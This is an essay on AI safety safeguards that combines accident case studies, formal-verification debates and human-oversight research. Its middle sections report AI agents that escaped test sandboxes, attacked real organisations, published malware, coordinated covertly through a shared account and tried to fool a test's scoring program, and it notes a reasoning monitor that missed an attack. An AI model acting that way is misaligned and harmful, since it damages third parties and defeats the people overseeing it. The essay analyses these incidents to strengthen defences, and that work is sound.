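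The Therac-25 could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in its path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this whatever the software did. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on the software to check that everything was in position.

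In March 1986 an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the letter for X-rays when she meant electrons, noticed, and corrected it within seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if an operator finished editing during that time, the screen showed the correction but a fault kept the machine from fully applying it. The treatment stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Minor malfunctions were routine on these machines, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

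Another patient in Tyler received an overdose in the same way three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then practised the keystrokes until they could produce the message at will, which AECL's engineers had not managed to do.

Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but it was only a nuisance there because the hardware stopped the beam. Few accidents allow a comparison this close to a controlled one, since both machines had the fault and injuries occurred only on the Therac-25, which lacked the independent protection.

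The case gives some support to each side. More operator training would probably not have helped, since the fault appeared only when a practised operator worked fast, and a hardware interlock would have protected the patient regardless of who was operating the machine. But people had decided that the interlocks were unnecessary. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors, so it could not show how much risk removing the interlocks would add. Two members of the hospital staff found the fault.

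For an AI agent, the equivalent of the missing interlock is any limit that does not depend on the agent behaving well. One example is giving the agent an account without access to the live database, rather than relying on the model to follow an instruction such as "do not touch the live database."

### Anthropic's unsealed tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards to add before release. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a mock computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure a model's full ability, the companies switch off the classifiers that would normally block such work. The main safeguard during the test is then the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model runs.

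Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models had reached the internet from test environments that were meant to be offline. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments, and Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the machines were online. The models did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet. While looking for their mock targets, they found real organisations and attacked them.

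In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real computers, which is why publishing is so hard to reverse. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact before publishing its account had not noticed the intrusions.

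Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found these incidents in six of them, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should still expect several failures.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but withdrew that view in a longer assessment, which also reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic had taken this too much at face value. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly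 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

The models behaved recklessly, and Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as planned. Both can be true, because limits are meant to contain a model that behaves badly, and a working one would have done so.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" and lists the changes:

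- A classifier now watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside testers who run pre-release models with reduced safeguards must check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and must first have the model itself try to escape under close supervision.
- Instructions must state what is in scope, and must tell the model that it should not use the internet instead of asserting that it has none.
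- Testers must confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere.

For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. By the end of August, most of that training and the external evaluations had resumed, but some high-risk training environments stayed paused until staff could review them.

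Anthropic tested several of the new controls on records of the incidents. The new blocking classifier caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier that limits autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main attacks. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's claim to be in a simulation also misled the monitor. Because these tests used known cases, they probably make the controls look more effective than they are.

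Some tests require internet access, so they can't be run in a sealed sandbox. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. For such tests, Anthropic now says it will work with the outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

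### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox while attempting a hacking test called ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, describe the limits OpenAI had set. Agents in the test were given no internet access, and OpenAI meant each one to work alone. The sandbox's only opening was an internal server from which the agents could install software. That server had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and the agents forced their way out through it.

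OpenAI had given many of its test and training runs a shared account on this server. As early as May, agents used that account to leave each other notes, which didn't require exploiting any flaws. Later they reached the internet by exploiting flaws that the server's developer did not know about. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but nobody can write a permission list that accounts for an undiscovered flaw.

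The flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why they had so long to do it. OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alarm on 19 July, and linked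 the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI allowed staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for ways to fool the software that scored the test. Some joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI reports that others declined for that reason.

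The inquiry was independent within limits. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools to read most of the material. The warnings of May and June were largely outside the inquiry's scope, so the account of how staff handled them comes from OpenAI.

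OpenAI had also set tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to test the limits placed on it, so checking that the tasks could be solved would itself have been a safeguard.

OpenAI already had other safeguards, but it had chosen where to use them and had not applied them to these tests. It runs monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and harness from its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Both figures call for some caution, because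 OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight and describes the second result as preliminary. OpenAI had a reason to leave off the classifiers that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only raises an alarm.

OpenAI responded with new technical barriers and new rules for staff. It removed the software server from the test environment and now runs risky code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer open a path to the internet. It also requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 27 June, staff had let the run continue without knowing how serious the problem was. Now, if a severe alert reaches the staff on duty and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they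 are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI paused a substantial amount of work after the attack. By 25 July it had shut down the research model behind most of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused AI training for two weeks and that its largest planned training runs were still on hold. Experts told the magazine that computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all work that involved its Astra models or was cyber-related, and kept a significant number of those projects paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

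### Who sets the limits

These cases came to light because limits failed, and successful limits rarely make news. After its July disclosure, however, Anthropic searched recent tests it had run inside its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It also found that models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to harm outside the sandbox.

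A limit on an agent protects against an untrained user's mistakes as long as it holds. A clerk whose agent has a read-only account can't delete the payroll with a careless instruction, whether or not the clerk has been trained. Technical safeguards alone can therefore prevent a large share of everyday accidents.

Somebody still has to set the account's permissions well, and Anthropic's experience suggests that effort alone doesn't guarantee good decisions. In April 2026, before any of the incidents came to light, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the failures occurred. In the same period, Anthropic found that automated checks had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the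 flags as false alarms.

Companies can hand some of these decisions to software. A program can test whether a sandbox is sealed before each run, and OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. The protection would then depend less on people, but someone would still have to choose which runs the system covers and how severe an alert must be before it acts. Someone must also decide whether to restart a stopped run, and OpenAI's revised procedures specify who may approve that.

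## Mathematical proof of safety and its assumptions

OpenAI's tests of its sandbox missed the flaws that its agents later exploited. A test covers only the cases that somebody tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. The most ambitious argument for relying on technical safeguards is therefore that engineers should prove an AI system safe before anyone uses it.

The basic technique is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precisely stated requirement. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a toy example. His group took a neural network that had learned to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn its method into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many sums.

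### The argument for requiring proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. Under their plan, engineers could require an AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works inside, because its computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions.

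In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed this into a general framework called guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

A company would need about three million trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million uses. By comparison, Anthropic's paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat its classifiers. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is difficult because hostile users look for failures that the trials missed.

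Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers can predict the load on a bridge far better than anyone can predict what a general-purpose AI will encounter.

### What the verifier certifies

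A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI, or a particular output from it, meets the specification according to the world model. For the pharmacist whose agent converts dosing tables, they might look like this:

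| Part | Hospital example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Every infusion pump reads the dose in micrograms | One hospital's pumps read it in milligrams |
| Specification | Every dose in the new table equals the dose in the old one | The old table already contained an error |
| Verifier | A program compares the two tables line by line | The program has a bug |

This verifier would catch the misplaced decimal point every time. But the proof would still be valid if one hospital's pumps used milligrams instead of micrograms, and patients there would get a thousand times the right dose.

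For more complicated systems, the verifier may certify a probability instead of a certainty. Let π be the AI's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and let m be the world model. The verifier then certifies that

P(the AI violates the specification, given π and m) ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is the highest risk that society will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally settle that level by collective deliberation.

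Finding a proof of safety can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, and a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code. Engineers can therefore let an AI they don't trust search for the proof. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof.

### Why the assumptions limit the guarantee

The certificate applies only if the world model and the specification are right. Let δ (delta) be the probability that either is wrong in a way that matters. With probability 1 − δ, both are right and the risk of harm is at most ε. With probability δ, at least one is wrong, and the proof then gives no protection, so the risk could be as high as 1. Therefore

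P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ)ε + δ ≤ ε + δ

Suppose the verifier certifies a risk of at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong. The total risk is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01, or just over 1%. Certifying a risk a thousand times lower would barely change that bound, while halving the chance of a wrong model would almost halve it.

This is an upper bound, and the actual risk could be much lower. If only one wrong model in a hundred led to harm, the total risk would be about one in 10,000. But the one-in-a-hundred figure can't come from the proof, because the proof relies on the model that is in doubt. People have to estimate it from tests, past accidents and knowledge of the setting.

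The chance of an error also grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most d. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only about 37% over a million, which an agent taking one action per second would reach in about 12 days. One remedy they suggest is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues.

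### The Boeing 737 MAX

A technical safety analysis can include a false assumption about people without anyone noticing that it is false. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

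In October 2018, one such sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart on the other side. MCAS responded to the false reading as Boeing had designed it to. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and all 157 people on board died.

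The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drawing on preliminary reports of the two accidents. Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate wrongly, but classified this as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and immediately correct it. These classifications determine the safety requirements for an aircraft's equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing's assumption about pilots helped set the standard that its software and sensors had to meet.

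Boeing had tried to check the assumption. Aerospace America reports that Boeing's test pilots practised overriding MCAS in a simulator in 2016. But Boeing moved the simulated tail directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so the pilots didn't face the other effects of a bad sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews had to deal with these at the same time as MCAS.

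Boeing's assumption had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. But that crew acted only after the plane's nose had been pushed down several times, and the NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

Although Boeing's analysis was not a formal proof, the crashes weaken one argument for formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues say an advantage of their approach is that developers must state their assumptions, which regulators and the public can then challenge. But stating a false assumption helps only if a reviewer realises that it is false. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the FAA approved the hazard classifications that depended on them.

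The case also gives little support for relying on pilots instead. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told crews to switch off the electric control and leave it off. The flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did switch it off, struggled to hold the nose up, and switched it back on shortly before the crash. A better technical design might have saved both aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, although each aircraft carried two. A proof that MCAS followed its code would have been correct on both flights. This fits the view of Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, that safety is a property of the whole system.

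### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Many critics doubt that anyone can make δ small for an AI that acts in the open world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about starting conditions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a provably safe AGI would need an infeasible amount of computing power. He adds that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

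The point about physics seems the least worrying. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in the conditions where an AI would operate, and that a specification can forbid the AI to leave those conditions. Biology is much harder, and they concede that even a perfect understanding of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the biological knowledge that some proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

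Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans. If it could, they reason, a model of the world accurate enough for a safety proof must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. A model inside the AI may also be useless to reviewers who can't read it.

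Proponents of mathematical safety proofs reply, more modestly, that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but a proof still requires people who know the setting, such as a hospital or an aircraft, well enough to spot a false belief.

The specification raises similar problems. A rule like "never harm anyone" can't be used until somebody defines harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Somebody still has to choose the default. If an AI moves one patient ahead of another on a waiting list, whether it has harmed the second patient depends on how long patients should normally expect to wait.

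Engineers often replace the intended goal with something easier to measure, but a capable AI may satisfy the measure without achieving the goal. For example, an AI required to keep a hospital's recorded infections below a limit could do so by ordering fewer tests.

### Proving less

The defenders' most convincing replies involve proving narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several targets, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in an approved location, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers need to model only the machine to prove that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list, but they would need to model biology to prove that every sequence it accepts is harmless. The narrower proof looks achievable, but it gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

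Another way to reduce δ is to assume less. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They propose that the model instead include a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier check that the system is safe for all of them. Boeing, for example, could have required the 737 MAX to stay controllable even if its pilots took a minute to diagnose the fault.

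Such a conservative model rules out more designs because it allows for a wider range of behaviour. If the hospital's model allows for a pharmacist who approves any dose, the system is safe only when software also caps the dose. That cap will block treatment for the rare patient who needs more. If staff can type a dose straight into the pump, no proof about the agent can guarantee that the ward is safe.

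Engineers can also put a gatekeeper, a separate verified program, between the AI and the world to block any action that lacks a valid safety proof. They then don't have to prove anything about the AI's inner workings, and its motives matter much less. An ordinary permission rule checks whether an agent may take an action, whereas a gatekeeper would also check the consequences that the world model predicts. A working gatekeeper could be both unattended and user-proof, which makes it the strongest candidate for a technical safeguard that works alone.

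A proof of safety would still depend on its world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors to watch for signs that the model is wrong and a simple backup system to take over if they find any. Shutting the system down instead could be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car's controller in traffic. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further, proposing agents that refine their own world models as they work and that detect and correct departures from the specification. Such agents are a research aim, although the parts of the proposal build on existing results.

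### The British programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. When ARIA published the original plan in early 2024, it hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

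The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but now considers that hope disproved.

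A gatekeeper doesn't restrain somebody who downloads a model and runs it without one, which is a serious problem for the original proposal. Tegmark's answer, in *Provably Safe AI*, is to outlaw AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law already treats medicines. That could work, but governments would have to pass and enforce such laws.

ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity, where a narrow proof can be very useful. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, gives some reason for optimism. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the work needed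 for such proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work.

ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as a way to eliminate entire classes of exploitable flaws, so verified software could have helped in the Hugging Face incident. But a proof would have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving each other notes through their shared account only if somebody had thought to forbid it in the specification. A proof about software also doesn't cover the hardware that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

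Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software but says it cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself. He thinks anyone who tried to use verified software instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete.

As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help reviewers find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Reviewers can do much of this work before a system is deployed, so the system might still run unattended. Whether it stayed safe regardless of what users did would depend on whether reviewers had found every assumption about user behavior.

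## People who monitor AI and approve its actions

Designers often assume that a person will catch what the software misses. Boeing assumed that pilots would, and the rules for the pharmacist's agent rely on a second pharmacist, who must approve the new dosing table before the wards use it. The European Union's AI Act is based on the same assumption. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains.

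Approval can't prevent misuse if the person approving intends the harm, and even someone who wants to prevent it may not be able to.

### Four steps that can each fail

To stop a bad action, a supervisor has to notice it, understand what it would do, judge that it is wrong, and intervene before it takes effect. When the agent asks to replace the wards' table, the second pharmacist must notice that this request matters more than the forty routine ones before it. She must understand that approving it will change doses in 300 hospitals, and judge that one dose is ten times too high even though the agent has described the conversion as complete. Then she must reject the request, which is easy only if the software waits for her approval before replacing the table. If she had an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each step, she would stop about 41% of bad actions.

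Supervisors often fail to understand a request because it doesn't show its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had told the software to approve everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

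People can also notice a problem and misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the hacking test continue after the alarm on 27 June.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a very tired person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues warn that making someone responsible without giving them the power to intervene creates only an illusion of human control.

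### Errors of omission and commission

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients the software warned about the dangerous drug, and for three it gave no warnings. For the other three it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one.

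| Software's warnings | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students rejected a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students did much worse with bad software than with none, even though the researchers had told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system. Part of the effect may come from the experiment's design, because a student who had just dealt with a false warning may have felt she had found the problem.

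The same figures show why hospitals buy such software. If students responded the same way however accurate the warnings were, software that was right 99% of the time would reduce the share of dangerous drugs they missed from 49% to about 9%. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) likewise note in *Automation bias* that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, though people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. Automation bias is therefore a much better argument against counting the person as an independent second check than against automation itself.

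Researchers used to associate automation bias with people doing several tasks at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found the bias in single tasks too, typically where people had to diagnose a problem and checking the machine's answer was hard. Reviewing an AI agent's work is often this kind of task.

### The ironies of automation

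The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest. The remaining tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Experiments on attention showed that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect problems instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. She added that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Understanding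 of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, cites research that people question automation less once they perceive it as right at least 70% of the time.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use and knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to gain this knowledge. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later generations would lack this experience.

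Bainbridge also identified a problem that practice can't solve. If engineers install a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, no one can check those decisions as they happen. People can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Strauch (2017), a retired official of the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the issues Bainbridge raised remained unresolved more than three decades later.

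Unlike a chemical plant or an aircraft, an agent that asks for approval can wait. The second pharmacist could spend all afternoon on the dosing table, and the delay would not cause an accident. She hurries because of her other work, which her employer can change.

### Drivers and pilots as supervisors

Untrained people can stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that usually works, as happened with Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested it in 2016 and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. A few weeks later, another driver died in a crash after Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

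The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles by sending them a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla offered a written summary with the update but required no training. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

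Telling drivers to pay attention had not worked. The recall tried to fix this human safeguard with a technical one, by having the car check that the driver was supervising it. This is sensible but limited, because a car can detect a hand on the wheel more easily than it can detect that the driver is thinking about something else.

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, but they may get little practice in taking over from the automation. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the two co-pilots to fly by hand at night and high altitude while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected,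 and all 228 people on board died.

The crew noticed at once that something was wrong but did not understand what, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Their intervention turned a brief loss of airspeed readings into a fatal stall. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The missing skill was partly one that the pilots had never had the chance to build, because autopilots normally fly that part of the journey, though people often describe the crash as a case of lost skill.

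### How people review an agent's requests

Someone who approves many similar requests tends to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

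A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 1 request in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of requests. To find out whether people are checking, somebody has to show them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would block an AI's dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

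The study supported Anthropic's wish to turn auto mode on by default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers guarding real projects might be more careful. People did better in two other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants refused about half of the prompts in which an agent went beyond its task, with rates from 33% to 60% across three ways of setting permissions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. But half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Developers at work almost never see an unsafe request, so Anthropic's study was more realistic in that respect.

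Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new ones, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

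Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give some support to the sceptical view. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for such reasons are paying attention, but mainly to whether the work is going well rather than whether it is dangerous. The users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, so the figures don't show that experience changed them.

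### A thousand reviewers

Suppose that 1,000 users each review 200 requests a day and that 1 request in 2,000 is harmful. Together they review 200,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The scenario is invented, but it can be combined with Anthropic's results:

| Who reviews | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Careful users (assumed) | 90% | 10 |
| Inattentive users (assumed) | 30% | 70 |
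| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | 86 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 95 |
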